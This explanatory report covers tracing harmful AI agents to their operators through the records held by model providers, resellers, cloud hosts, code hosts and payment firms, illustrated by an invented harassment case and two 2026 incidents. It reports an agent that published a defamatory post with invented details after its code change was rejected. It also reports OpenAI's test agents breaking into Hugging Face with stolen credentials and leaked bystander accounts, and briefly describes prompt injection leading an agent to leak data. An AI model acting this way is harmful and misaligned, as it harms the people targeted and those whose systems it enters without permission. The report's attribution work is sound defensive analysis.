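# Tracing a harmful AI agent to its operator through provider records

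## What it takes to trace an agent to a person

An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop and uses tools to take actions such as posting messages, making payments or running code. Its operator is the person or organisation that starts it and controls its instructions and tools. When an agent harasses someone or damages a computer system, the victim usually sees what the agent did but nothing about the operator. Attribution means tracing the observed action to the account behind it, and then tracing that account to a person.

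Most of the evidence is split among the companies the operator had to deal with: the model provider, the company that rented out the machine, the payment firm, and the platform where the harm took place.

Agents could in principle carry identification instead. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes "traceable identity" among its principles for agents, meaning verifiable identifiers that show which agent did what, on whose behalf and with what authorisation. Few agents come close to this. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) reviewed the public documentation of 30 widely used agents and found only 7 whose makers publish the stable browser identifiers and network addresses that a website would need to recognise them. Six agents presented themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers on home or local connections. For 21 of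 the 30, the researchers found no documentation that the agent discloses by default that it is an AI. One product, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, cryptographically signs its web requests, so a website can confirm that a request came from ChatGPT Agent but not which customer asked for it.

### The parts of an agent

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, divides an agent into a model, a harness and a scaffold. The model is a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. The harness is the software that runs the model in a loop. It turns each step the model plans into an action and returns the result to the model, which then plans the next step. The scaffold is additional software that connects the model to particular tools and services. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) instead uses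 "scaffolding" for both the tools and the connecting code. The machine that runs the harness and the accounts through which the agent acts on the world also matter for tracing.

In an invented case, Paul wants to frighten a former colleague, Dana. He rents a small server from a cloud host and installs a free harness on it. He opens an account with a model provider, a company that runs a model and sells access to it. The provider gives him a secret key for its API, the interface through which customers' software sends requests. He also registers six accounts on a social platform. The agent then reads whatever Dana posts, uses the model to write replies, and sends forty of them a day from the six accounts.

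Paul has now left traces with several companies. The model provider receives every prompt and returns every reply. The cloud host rents him the machine and assigns its network address. The social platform carries the messages, and a card company has processed his payments to the host and the model provider. None of them needs to know that the others are involved.

Nearly all the products that Staufer and colleagues indexed depend on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, and most of the companies selling those products do not make the models. A person who misuses such a product may have an account only with the company that sells it. In that case, the model provider's log leads first to that company, which is the provider's customer. Control of an agent can also be divided, as it is with HubSpot's Breeze agents. A business customer fills in a template, HubSpot runs the agent and OpenAI supplies the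 model. Neither HubSpot nor the business can fully see what the other contributed.

Paul could also have avoided using a model provider. An operator with suitable hardware can download a model and run it on machines he controls (a self-hosted model), so no provider logs the calls.

### Five links

A full trace connects five things: the harmful action, the platform account or network address it came from, the machine or model session behind that account or address, the provider account controlling the machine or session, and the responsible person. A session here is one continuous run of model calls that a provider logs under one account. Each connection needs evidence, and a trace can fail at any of them.

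| Step | Evidence that joins the two | How the step can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful action to platform account or network address | The platform's log of which account posted the message, when, and from which address | The account is a throwaway, and the address belongs to a relay service |
| Platform account or address to machine or model session | A host's or internet provider's record of who held the address at that minute; message text that matches a logged model reply | Many customers share the address; the relay keeps no logs; the operator rewrites the text or runs the model himself |
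| Machine or session to provider account | The customer number or API key logged with the lease or the call | Someone stole the key, or the account belongs to a company that resells access |
| Provider account to responsible person | Name, payment details, login addresses, and evidence from outside the account | The identity is false or borrowed, several people share the account, or the user acts for someone else |

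Most of these difficulties are older than agents. Herbert Lin's *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, a 2016 essay for the Hoover Institution, imagines an attack on a US military computer in San Francisco. The traffic comes from a computer in Arkansas that belongs to Karen, but an intruder in Greece called George has taken it over. Investigators can find the Arkansas computer's IP address, look up the internet provider that controls it and subpoena the subscriber's name. The provider may be unable to identify the subscriber, because it kept the relevant log only briefly or because it shares one address among many customers. If it does name Karen, investigators have to search her computer for clues to the next machine in the chain. With luck they reach George's machine, but the clues may run out first.

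Intermediate machines in other countries make tracing much harder. In *Untangling Attribution*, Clark and Landau (2011) thought it would be a mistake to redesign the internet so that every packet of data could be traced to a person, as some had proposed. They reasoned that the most serious threat to the United States was data theft by attackers in other jurisdictions.

If an agent uses a hosted model, investigators have a second way to trace it. Paul can put any number of relays between his server and the social platform, but his agent still has to send its prompts to the model provider, which records them under an account. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues base their whole approach to attribution on these records in *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026). If someone can match Dana's messages to the provider's log, they can trace the text directly to the account, regardless of the relays.

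### What the victim sees and what the provider sees

That match is hard to make because the evidence is split between Dana and the model provider. Dana has the messages, their times and the names of six accounts, but she cannot tell which model wrote the messages, let alone under which account. The provider has Paul's account and the text of his agent's API calls, including the replies it returned. It cannot see whether or where the agent posted those replies, because that happened on machines it cannot observe. Chocron and colleagues call this the observability gap. A complaint from Dana would not be enough to close it, because the provider has no efficient way to find one session among the many running at the same time. They propose using a canary, a distinctive signal placed where the agent will read it so that the provider can search for it later.

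OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), a report on accounts the company had banned, shows this gap. One group of users, probably in China, had ChatGPT draft emails to American officials and policy analysts. OpenAI could read the drafts but could not determine whether anyone had sent them. Another account, linked to the Russian media network Rybar, produced short comments in batches. OpenAI's investigators searched the public web and found exact matches for six of the seven tweets in one batch, each posted on X by a different account. They could not confirm how the text had got from ChatGPT to those accounts. A third investigation began only after Meta passed on a lead. Much of this activity was people typing prompts by hand, but the provider would be in the same position if an agent had done it.

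The victim's evidence can be just as incomplete. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed an intrusion by agents in July 2026 without knowing which model the agents ran on (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*).

### Which model, which account, which person

"Whose agent was it?" is at least three questions, and answering one may not help much with the others.

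Knowing which model wrote a message narrows the search to the companies that offer the model. Researchers have methods for recognising a model from its output, but as Chocron and colleagues point out, every customer of a provider shares the same model, so these methods cannot distinguish Paul from the other customers. If the model is open and hosted by several companies, an investigator still does not know which provider to ask. Some operators also use more than one model. Chocron and colleagues cite a lone attacker who broke into several Mexican government bodies with Claude Code and GPT-4.1, which come from different companies.

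A provider's logs can show which account ran the agent, at least when the operator used a hosted model. The account holder, the person or organisation whose name is on the account, may be someone other than the operator. Lin compares this to a fatal road accident, where knowing that John Doe's car hit the pedestrian does not establish that he was driving.

Who is responsible for the harm is a separate question, partly of law and politics. In Lin's story, George is a Chinese citizen who works from Greece and belongs to a Russian crime group whose head is friends with an intelligence officer. Lin thinks one could plausibly hold any of several parties responsible, and that more technical evidence would not settle the question. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), which describes two clusters of banned accounts, raises a similar problem. The users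 in one cluster were probably a social media team at a private Chinese technology company working for provincial government clients, so responsibility could lie with the staff, the employer or the clients. OpenAI could not establish the precise institutional affiliation of the users in the other cluster.

Platforms sometimes try to make a person responsible for an automated account by contract. The corporate terms of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, allow "machine accounts" for automated tasks if an individual human registers the account, supplies a valid email address and takes responsibility for what it does. But a valid email address does not verify the person's name, and the same terms let several users direct one machine account.

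The usual answer, the owner, fits some cases badly. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes getting agents to act directly against the interests of their own nominal owners, for instance by destroying files, and asks whether the framework's developers or the model provider might be to blame. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) raises the possibility that an owner dies while the agent keeps running, or hides control of it behind shell companies. In either case, every earlier step of the trace could succeed without leading to a person.

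### Careless and deliberate operators

Unlike Paul, many operators of harmful agents will not have meant to do harm. Chocron and colleagues describe a customer-service agent instructed to reduce cancellations. It discovers that guilt-laden messages work and escalates until it is harassing people. To the recipient, this could look much like what Dana received.

The records behind a company's retention agent would probably look different. The company has no reason to hide, so its real name would probably be on the account and its own card would be paying the bills. The instructions in the log would describe a legitimate task, and the later calls would show the agent drifting away from it. Paul's instructions, by contrast, name Dana. The log that identifies the account is therefore also evidence about intent, which matters a good deal to whoever decides between a warning and a prosecution.

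Operators who cause harm deliberately try to leave fewer traces, but trying to hide also leaves evidence. The users who drafted emails to American officials wrote as employees of a Hong Kong consultancy and connected through VPNs, services that hide a user's network address. OpenAI noticed that they prompted in the simplified characters typical of mainland China and mostly worked during mainland business hours. Investigators can use clues like these to place a group of users in a country, but rarely to identify a person.

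Prompt injection falls between the two. For example, a stranger hides an instruction in a web page, and an agent that reads the page starts sending out private data. The trace leads to the agent's operator, who neither wrote the instruction nor wanted the result. The stranger may have no account with the model provider, so investigators would have to start again from the web page to find them.

Older work on attribution mostly left accidents aside. Lin notes that attribution usually comes up only after investigators have concluded there was foul play. For agents, it should cover accidents too. OpenAI described its models' part in the Hugging Face intrusion as unintended, but the victim still needed to know where the attack came from.

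### Whether agents are harder to trace than people

In principle, agents are no harder to trace than people. Chocron and colleagues, who have reason to stress the problem of anonymous agents, write that agents are "not inherently more anonymous than humans", since they use the same accounts and networks and leave the same kinds of metadata. A human harasser can also open throwaway accounts and hide behind a relay. An agent on a hosted model is easier to trace in one respect, because a company has a log of the text that went into each message, and no such log exists for a person who types the insults himself.

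That advantage disappears with a self-hosted model. Chocron and colleagues expect even malicious operators to keep using hosted models, because those are the most capable and the easiest to use. They cite a suspected Chinese state group that used Claude Code in an espionage campaign against about thirty targets. Their argument is more convincing for hacking than for harassment, since a modest model on Paul's own computer could do everything his agent does. One user in OpenAI's February report also described covert influence operations that relied partly on locally run Chinese models.

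Chocron and colleagues accept that existing methods are good enough for any single incident, but they expect the number of incidents to outgrow the number of investigators. To trace an agent, investigators gather platform records, server logs and payment trails, use legal process where they need it, and follow the evidence to the operator. Each incident needs its own investigation across several organisations, while one operator can run many agents at once and one task can start several sessions. As evidence of the coming growth, Chocron and colleagues cite reports of software vulnerabilities, which rose 263% between 2020 and 2025 and left the US agency that processes them with a growing backlog. They also cite a forecast that 40% of business applications would include task-specific agents by the end of 2026. Neither figure counts harmful agents, so their expectation is reasonable but has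 not yet been confirmed by direct measurement.

Unintended harm also changes the purpose of a trace. Unlike someone who sends threats, the operator of a misconfigured agent may not know that anything is wrong, and the agent will carry on until somebody reaches him. Getting the agent switched off may matter more to its victims than learning the operator's name. A model provider that has found the right session can warn the account holder or suspend the account without telling the victims who the operator is.

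## Two incidents in 2026 and how the operators became known

In two incidents in 2026, the victims of AI agents could see what the agents had done but not who was running them. In February an agent published an attack on a volunteer programmer, and in July a group of agents broke into Hugging Face. Some information about each operator came out within days, but not because a provider had to hand over a customer's records.

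### An attack by an agent called MJ Rathbun

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. People download it about 130 million times a month, and its maintainers decide which proposed changes go into the code. After a surge of poor submissions written with AI, they had begun to require that each change involve a human who understood it. So when an agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change, Shambaugh closed the proposal as a matter of routine. He tells the story in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), the first of four posts on his blog, The Shamblog.

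On 11 February the agent published a post of about 1,100 words with Shambaugh's name in the title. The agent had gone through his past contributions and searched the web for personal information about him. The post accused him of prejudice, insecurity and hypocrisy, and presented invented details as fact. In the second Shamblog post, Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he had seen took the agent's side, generally where someone had linked directly to the agent's post.

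Shambaugh started with two of the five things that a full trace connects, the harmful action and the platform account, which was "crabby-rathbun" on GitHub. He also knew that the agent ran on OpenClaw, a free harness that people install on their own computers. Neither the account nor the harness led him to a person. OpenClaw was on hundreds of thousands of machines, running a mixture of commercial and open models, and no central company could switch off a particular agent. The profile photograph didn't help either, because a reader of the blog traced it through a reverse image search to Mary Jane Rathbun, an American zoologist who specialised in crustaceans and died in 1943.

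Asking the agent did not help either. In one comment, it described guidance from its operator but also said it was its own deployer. Shambaugh considered the comment confused and gave it little weight.

Shambaugh then appealed to the owner directly in the third of The Shamblog's posts, asking anyone running an OpenClaw agent to check whether this one was theirs and offering to let the owner stay anonymous. As proof, the owner was to send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of Rathbun's accounts. This was a sensible way to weed out impostors, but it would have proved that the person controlled the account without revealing who they were.

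### What the operator disclosed

About six days after the attack, someone claiming to be the operator posted a statement on the agent's blog but declined to give a name. The fourth of The Shamblog's posts reproduces much of the statement and examines it at length.

The operator described the agent as a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to open-source scientific software. Its instructions were to find bugs, fix them, propose the fixes and blog about the work. The operator claimed to have supervised it with messages of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me", and denied ordering the attack or reading it before it was published. After hearing about the negative reaction, the operator told the agent to "act more professional". The agent kept running for six days after the attack, and the operator did not explain why in the statement. The Decoder's *The operator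 behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the operator's conditional apology: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize."

The technical setup matters more for tracing. The agent ran on a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the rest of the real one. It had its own accounts and none of the operator's. The operator said this was to keep personal data from leaking, an ordinary precaution when giving an unpredictable program access to the internet. But it also made the operator's name unlikely to appear on anything the agent published. A careful hobbyist and a harasser would use much the same setup, so the separation is poor evidence of bad intent.

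The operator also switched between models from several providers so that no one company could see everything the agent was doing. This makes it harder for a provider to notice a worrying pattern, but it does less to protect the operator's identity. Each extra commercial provider holds another account record, and an investigator who found the call that produced the attack would need only the provider that handled it. Shambaugh could not trace the agent from outside, and he called it "untraceable" a few days before the statement appeared, but GitHub and any commercial model providers would have held account records of some kind.

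### What public forensics could establish

Much of a GitHub account's activity is public. When Shambaugh asked for help analysing it, a reader named Robert Lehmann sent him a spreadsheet showing how to extract the data. Shambaugh used the method to compile a fuller record, which he published.

The account had been active at regular intervals for 59 hours without a real break, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. It posted the attack eight hours into that stretch, which also included the original code proposal and the agent's later apology. No one person works like that, so the pattern is good evidence that software was operating the account. It is weaker evidence about who decided on the attack, because the operator could have sent the agent a one-line instruction at any point in those 59 hours without leaving a trace on GitHub.

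Shambaugh also plotted the agent's activity by time of day, which might have indicated its operator's time zone. But the agent spent much of its time replying to other people, so he concluded that the plot mostly reflected when American users were awake. Working hours had helped OpenAI locate the people drafting emails to American officials, but when an agent runs all night, its hours of activity are much weaker evidence of where its operator is.

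The agent's posts had the usual marks of AI prose, while the operator's statement rambled and had spelling mistakes. The statement also used curly apostrophes where the agent's posts used straight ones, which suggested to Shambaugh that someone had written it in a word processor and pasted it in. These differences support the view that a human wrote the statement, and its appearance on the agent's blog shows that this person had access to the blog, but neither reveals who the person was.

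Shambaugh set out three explanations of how the attack came about and gave his own odds for each.

He estimated a 75% probability that the agent wrote and published the attack without the operator directing or approving it. Besides the 59 hours, he cited the agent's speed in researching him and producing back-to-back posts of around a thousand words each, which was faster than a person could have worked by hand. The agent later apologised and attacked nobody else, which would be odd behaviour for a troll. The attack also stayed online after the apology, which suggested that nobody was monitoring the blog. The 75% covered two possibilities. The operator may have written the agent's personality file to be combative, with lines such as "Don't stand down", or the agent may have made the file more combative itself, since OpenClaw's default version includes an instruction for the agent to revise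 it. The operator claimed not to know when the "Don't stand down" line had appeared.

Shambaugh estimated a 20% chance that the operator had ordered the attack or had watched it happen and approved. The operator was anonymous, had an obvious reason to play down their part, could have invented the personality file, and had waited six days to speak. There was also a possible profit motive, because someone had created a RATHBUN cryptocurrency within an hour or two of the story going viral, but Shambaugh thought it was more likely the work of unconnected opportunists.

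The remaining 5% was for a human pretending to be an agent. Nothing quite like this attack had happened before, and there was some precedent for humans posing as agents. Shambaugh cites an early Tsinghua University study that estimated that humans posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social platform for agents.

These figures are Shambaugh's own judgement. He was a well-informed victim, but he had no formal way of calculating them. Under all three explanations, the person to find is whoever controlled the account. The explanations differ on whether that person was careless or malicious, which the model providers' logs could probably have shown. Shambaugh had only the record of the agent's actions on GitHub.

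### Whether anyone named the operator

The operator's name has not been confirmed. Shambaugh wrote that he had found clues to the operator's location and demographic but would not share them, because he didn't think a witch hunt would be productive. Amateurs online also tried to identify the operator. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and asked GitHub to keep the account up as a public record. The account then became inactive.

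In June 2026, the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, still listed the deployer as unknown in its entry for the case, *Incident 1373*. The entry links to six reports, four of them Shambaugh's own posts, and none is about a lawsuit, a subpoena or a police inquiry. No such step against the operator has come to light elsewhere. The case therefore provides no evidence on whether a legal demand for the records would have worked, and Shambaugh may not have wanted to make one.

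### The Hugging Face intrusion, day by day

Hugging Face began with far more evidence than Shambaugh and more people to examine it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes a log of more than 17,000 recorded events, which the company had analysed with its own AI agents. The company could tell that an autonomous agent system had carried out the intrusion, but not whether the model behind it was hosted or run privately by the attacker. It had brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

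The source turned out to be OpenAI, which had been testing the hacking abilities of its own models. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date in July 2026 | Event | What the companies knew about the source |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 13 July | Agents from OpenAI's tests act against outside services. The compromise of Hugging Face's production systems runs from 11 to 13 July. | Neither company has connected the intrusion with OpenAI. |
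| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion publicly. | Hugging Face knows that agents did it, but not whose. |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data. | OpenAI does not suspect itself. |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool at OpenAI raises an alert about unusual activity in its research systems. | OpenAI links the alert to its own tests, but not to Hugging Face. |
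| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored, and gets in touch again. | The two companies compare findings and make the connection. |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses publicly that its models were responsible. | The source is public. |

This sequence took some time to become public. When OpenAI (2026) announced its models' involvement on 21 July, it said its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. That is consistent with the 19 July alert, but the announcement doesn't explain how OpenAI learned that the activity was connected to Hugging Face. Eight days later, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) still listed when OpenAI made this connection among the open questions. It also cited a Reuters report that Hugging Face had notified the FBI, which declined to comment.

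OpenAI gave the answer in August, in a talk at the Black Hat security conference. Willison (2026) compiled a chronology from the video of the talk in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. It dates OpenAI's first contact with Hugging Face to 16 July, a day earlier than the technical report does, but both give the same order of events and date the match to 20 July.

The alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and by 17:37 OpenAI's staff had begun to stop the test runs responsible. With full access to its own systems, the company could therefore trace suspicious activity to the responsible runs in under six hours. But the alert came six days after the intrusion had ended, and OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

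### How the two sets of records matched

OpenAI's investigators found that the agents had been storing files in an account on a service run by another company, which the technical report calls "Organization 1". The files included credentials for Hugging Face's systems. On 20 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face so that it could revoke and replace these credentials, not to find out whether OpenAI had attacked it.

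Hugging Face replied that it had already rotated two of the credentials OpenAI's agents had acquired while responding to the intrusion, so it already knew that an attacker had taken them. This was a strong hint that the agents were that attacker, though two intruders can hold copies of the same stolen credential. OpenAI is also cautious, writing that the overlap made it possible that the companies were investigating the same incident.

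Hugging Face then supplied two more points of overlap. Its investigation had turned up the hostname (the name that identifies a machine on a network) of a server at OpenAI, and it had also come across the Organization 1 account. A shared credential or a shared storage account might each have another explanation, but it is hard to think of one that covers both and also accounts for the hostname.

The hostname looks like the most direct of the three clues, because it pointed to a particular company. OpenAI doesn't say when Hugging Face first found it, and the name may not have meant much to anyone who didn't already know the server. Hugging Face might have identified the operator alone if it could tell who owned the server, but otherwise it couldn't have used the clue until it was talking to someone from OpenAI.

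If the police had started a conventional trace by demanding the subscriber's details for the Organization 1 account, they would have received the name of a bystander. The agents had used the account of an ordinary user of that service after the user's credential leaked. OpenAI reported in its 28 July update that the agents had used four such accounts during the incident, each on a different service.

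Recognising the model from its output would also have been difficult. The agents ran partly on GPT-5.6 Sol but mostly on a research prototype that OpenAI had never released, so outsiders would have had no samples of the prototype's output to compare.

There is still good reason to trust the attribution. OpenAI was admitting to something that damaged its reputation, and Hugging Face confirmed the details that its own investigation also covered. OpenAI also hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to check its key findings. The statement from Rathbun's operator had no comparable support. It was anonymous and played down its author's role, and Shambaugh could check only the parts that had left public traces.

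### A confession and a comparison of records

Both operators came forward voluntarily. Rathbun's operator admitted to running the agent, whose account was already publicly visible, and described the setup and their intentions but remained anonymous. OpenAI did not know at first that it was responsible. Its role became public the day after it compared records with Hugging Face.

The July match also depended on favourable circumstances. OpenAI was both the operator and the model provider, so one company knew what the agents had done and who was running them. It had a security team and was already a customer of the victim. Even so, the contact on 17 July didn't produce a match, because OpenAI was asking about its own data and had not yet found anything to compare. The useful exchange came three days later, once each side had specific items the other could look up.

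Little of this would apply to a deliberate harasser. Paul, the invented operator who used an agent to harass his former colleague Dana, would not call her to share what he knew. His model provider might find suspicious text in its logs, but it would have no particular reason to contact Dana, and she would have no hostname or credential to give the provider.

Neither incident tested whether a provider can be made to identify an anonymous customer. The July incident involved no anonymous customer, and the later state investigations of OpenAI concern a company that had already identified itself. The February incident did involve an anonymous operator, but the operator made a statement before any known legal demand. If the operator had stayed silent, Shambaugh could only have sought records from GitHub or the model providers, and what he learned would have depended on what they had kept.

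## What each kind of provider records

Providers divide customer data into subscriber records and content. Subscriber records describe the account: the customer's name, address and payment method, and the times and IP addresses of logins. Content is the substance of what the customer sent or received. In its report on government requests for the second half of 2025, Anthropic counts prompts and responses as content, and names, email addresses and other basic account details as non-content.

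For tracing an operator, how an item got into the provider's file matters more than whether it is content, which US law protects more strongly than other records. Customers type in some items themselves, and the provider may never check them. The provider's servers record others automatically. Even a "verified" item can be weaker evidence than it seems, because a customer who confirms an email address may have created the mailbox under a false name five minutes earlier.

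The same items turn up at nearly every kind of provider.

| Record | How it arises | What the provider checks | What it can prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name and postal address | The customer types them in | Often nothing | Little, unless they match a record that someone did check |
| Email address | The customer types it in and usually clicks a link in a message | That someone can open the mailbox | Which email service to ask next |
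| Phone number | The customer types it in and may have to enter a code from a text message | That someone can receive texts at that number | Which phone company to ask next |
| Payment card | The customer types in the number and the bank approves the charge | That the card works | Which bank to ask next |
| IP address and time | The provider's server records them at each connection | Nothing further; the customer cannot type in a false address but can connect through a relay | Which connection reached the provider at that moment |
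| API key | The provider generates it | That the key is valid, on every call | That the caller had the key |
| Prompts, replies, files and messages | They pass through the provider's machines or stay on them | Not whether they are true | What the agent received and produced |
| Identity document | The customer uploads it on request | That it looks genuine and, in some checks, matches a photograph | Whose document passed the check |

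### Model providers

OpenAI collects account holders' names, contact information, dates of birth, payment information and transaction history, according to its *US privacy policy* (2026). It also logs the IP address, browser, device, date and time of each visit, and estimates the user's general location from the IP address. Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* (2024), since replaced, has a similar list that includes the phone number given at sign-up and the user's internet provider. Customers can invent a name and date of birth, so the automatic records are usually better evidence than the details customers enter themselves.

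Anthropic has since added a stronger record for some users. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* reports that a policy in force since 8 July 2026 allows the company to require a government identity document and a selfie. The record may include an image of the document, its number, the person's date of birth, a photo or video, and a template of the face computed from that image, according to ThePrint. Anthropic also keeps the outcome of the check.

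A check like this could let an investigator link the account to a verified name without involving another company. But VPN Central's *Anthropic Privacy Policy Adds Age and Identity Verification Language for Claude Users* (2026) reports that the change covers the consumer plans but not the Claude Developer Platform, where customers get API keys. Paul's agent uses an API, so this change alone would not have put his passport on file.

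A model provider's second kind of evidence is its log of calls. Chocron and colleagues' design assumes that the provider keeps each call's input, output, time, session identifier and account, but they don't establish that any particular company does. OpenAI's privacy policy doesn't settle whether OpenAI keeps these records, because it excludes content that the company processes for API customers under its agreements with them.

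Where such a log exists, it can contain much more than the harmful message. A model has no memory between calls, so the harness normally sends the operator's instructions and the recent history again with each call. One entry from Paul's agent could include his instructions about Dana, the post the agent was answering and the name of the social account it was about to use. Many coding agents also send the name of the folder they are working in, which often includes the user's login name. None of this is verified, but an operator is less likely to have thought to disguise it.

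A provider may hold a piece of information without being able to search by it. In its guidance on civil requests, OpenAI (2026) warns that it may be unable to find an account from a name, IP address, physical address or phone number alone. It gives an email address as an example of a sufficient identifier. OpenAI (2026) also requires requests from government agencies to identify the account unambiguously. Dana could not meet either condition with only the messages and the names of six social accounts.

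### Resellers and business customers

The account in a model provider's log may belong to an app maker or to a reseller, a company that offers models from several providers through one API and one bill.

OpenRouter is a large reseller of this kind. If Paul used it, he would send each prompt to OpenRouter, which would pass it to the model provider. According to OpenRouter's *User Tracking*, when a model provider requires a user identity, OpenRouter sends a hash, a string that a one-way calculation produces from the original identifier. OpenRouter's customers can add an identifier for each of their users, which OpenRouter includes in the hash calculation without forwarding the original. If a customer adds none, all of that customer's requests share one identity.

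The reseller's own file is closer to an ordinary account record. OpenRouter's *Privacy Policy* (2025) covers registration details, credit purchases, IP addresses and device information. By default, OpenRouter keeps data about each request, such as the number of tokens (the units of text a model processes) and how long the reply took, but does not store prompts or responses. It may keep the text if the customer opts in, if screening flags possible child sexual abuse material, or if the request goes to certain models that require retention to prevent abuse.

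The two companies may hold different parts of the evidence. The model provider may have the threatening text and a hash, while OpenRouter has the account and a record of a request's time and token count. OpenRouter produces the hash, so it can presumably match it to an account, though its documentation does not describe doing this for investigators. If it cannot, the time and token count might still narrow the search.

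By default, OpenRouter does not keep the text of calls, so searching its logs for a canary would usually find nothing. This complicates the tracing method that Chocron and colleagues propose, which covers models served through OpenRouter and assumes that the company serving the model keeps the text of each call. The investigator would have to search the logs of the company that ran the model and then return to OpenRouter to identify the account.

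Business customers can unintentionally hide from a model provider which of their users made a request. In *Forward user identity to upstream providers for per-user cost attribution*, matifali describes a company whose staff reached Anthropic and OpenAI through software called AI Bridge. The company wanted to see what each employee was costing it, but on the model provider's side every request appeared to come from the same API key. AI Bridge had authenticated each employee but was not passing their identities on to the provider.

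Model providers offer a partial remedy. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends, but does not require, that business customers attach a stable identifier for each of their own users, and suggests hashing the username or email address first. Vercel's *Safety identifiers*, the instructions for another reseller's service, likewise asks for an opaque identifier of up to 64 characters with no personal information. Both allow a session number for users who have not signed in, and that number may not lead to any account.

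A hash cannot simply be reversed, but investigators can use it to check whether a record matches someone they already suspect. If an app hashed email addresses by a standard method without first adding a secret value, anyone who had Paul's address could hash it the same way and compare the results. This method is less useful for finding a suspect.

Some intermediaries have little information to give investigators. Costr, a small reseller, stores an email address, a scrambled password, usage counts and a customer number from the payment firm Stripe, but not prompts, according to its *Privacy Policy*. DuckDuckGo goes further for its chatbot service. According to its *Do any of these providers see my prompts?*, the company removes the user's IP address and sends the prompt through its own servers, so the prompt appears to come from DuckDuckGo.

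An app may also buy from a reseller that itself buys from another reseller, and investigators have to identify each additional company and ask it for records. Anthropic generally asks government agencies that want data on an API or business customer to approach that customer first. This makes sense when the customer is a known company with records of its own users, but is little help when nobody outside Anthropic knows who the customer is.

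### Cloud hosts

A cloud host's subscriber records look much like a model provider's. Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, collects information including names, addresses, phone numbers, email addresses, payment information and IP addresses, according to *Personal Information Collection Scope*, a summary of its privacy notice by the policy-monitoring site ConductAtlas. The categories have changed little since 2016, when Amazon's *Information Request Report* treated the name, address, email address, billing information and date of account creation as non-content.

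Of these companies, only the host has a record of which customer was renting the machine at a particular network address. Addresses move from one customer to the next, so the host needs both the address and the time to identify the customer. If Dana's social platform logged a post from one of the host's addresses at 14:07, the host can look up who had that address then. This proves which account rented the machine, though an intruder could have been using it.

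The disk of the rented virtual machine that runs Paul's harness may be even more useful. It would normally contain his instructions to the agent, the agent's notes, the login details for the six social accounts and the API key for the model provider. In DigitalOcean's *Transparency Report*, content includes backup files and copies of these machines, which the company calls Droplets.

That key would lead directly to the model account, because the model provider generated it and knows which account it belongs to. Nobody would have to match Dana's messages against a log. But the host does not routinely read its customers' disks, and it can copy only what still exists. If Paul deletes the server and has no backups, the host may still have the rental record but nothing that was on the machine.

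### Code hosts, social networks and email services

Platforms where agents act in public often ask operators for less information than companies that charge money do. An operator can usually open a free account with an email address and a password. However, the platform has a detailed record of how the account is used.

GitHub's *Guidelines for Legal Requests of User Data* lists what the company can supply. Basic account information covers any names and email addresses on the account, billing information, the registration date, the IP address used to register, and the IP addresses used at a specified time. GitHub warns that some fields are optional and that it may not have collected or kept others. More detailed records include access logs over a period and the contents of private repositories, where users keep their code.

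The IP address recorded at registration can be especially useful when an agent uses the account. The agent's daily activity comes from wherever its harness runs, perhaps a rented server, but a person is more likely to have opened the account by hand, in a browser at home or at work. If the operator forgot to use a relay then, the registration address could help identify them more than thousands of later entries.

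Accounts can also lead to other accounts. According to its current privacy statement (GitHub, 2026), GitHub may receive a name and email address from a service such as Google when a user signs in through it. That identity may be better established than the one on the user's public profile. An employer or school that supplies an account also manages it and can identify the person who received it. For an organisation account, GitHub initially provides only the owners' names and email addresses and details of the account's creation. It requires a further request before it provides anything about other members.

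Social networks keep similar records. Meta's *Information for law enforcement authorities* says that basic subscriber records may include a name, length of service, credit card information, email addresses and recent login addresses, if available. Paul's six accounts are free, so there may be no card information. But if he manages them all from one server, the login records will show the same address for all six, which is good evidence that they belong to one operation. Automattic, which runs the blogging service WordPress.com, may have to produce much the same information in response to a subpoena, if it has it.

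An email service has two kinds of evidence, the account file and the mailbox. The account file will usually contain login addresses and perhaps a second email address or phone number for recovering a lost password. The mailbox may contain confirmation messages from the social platform, receipts from the cloud host and billing notices from the model provider, unless Paul has deleted them. An investigator who can lawfully read it may learn of companies that nobody had thought to ask for records.

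### Following a card payment to the bank

If the customer pays by card, someone has usually checked their name against an official document, even if none of the providers described so far has. Following the payment leads to that record.

Suppose Paul pays his model provider $20 with his own credit card. On most websites, a payment processor such as Stripe supplies the card form and receives the card number directly. The model provider gets a token that stands in for the card, which it typically stores with the last four digits, the expiry date and any billing details Paul entered. GitHub (2018) stated that it left the collection and processing of card numbers to an outside processor, and its current privacy statement still lists card processing among the services it may get from vendors.

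The processor then sends a request to the bank that issued the card, through the merchant's bank and a card network such as Visa. The opening digits of the card number identify the issuing bank. That bank checks that the card is valid and that the money or credit is available, then approves or refuses the charge. An approval returns by the same route.

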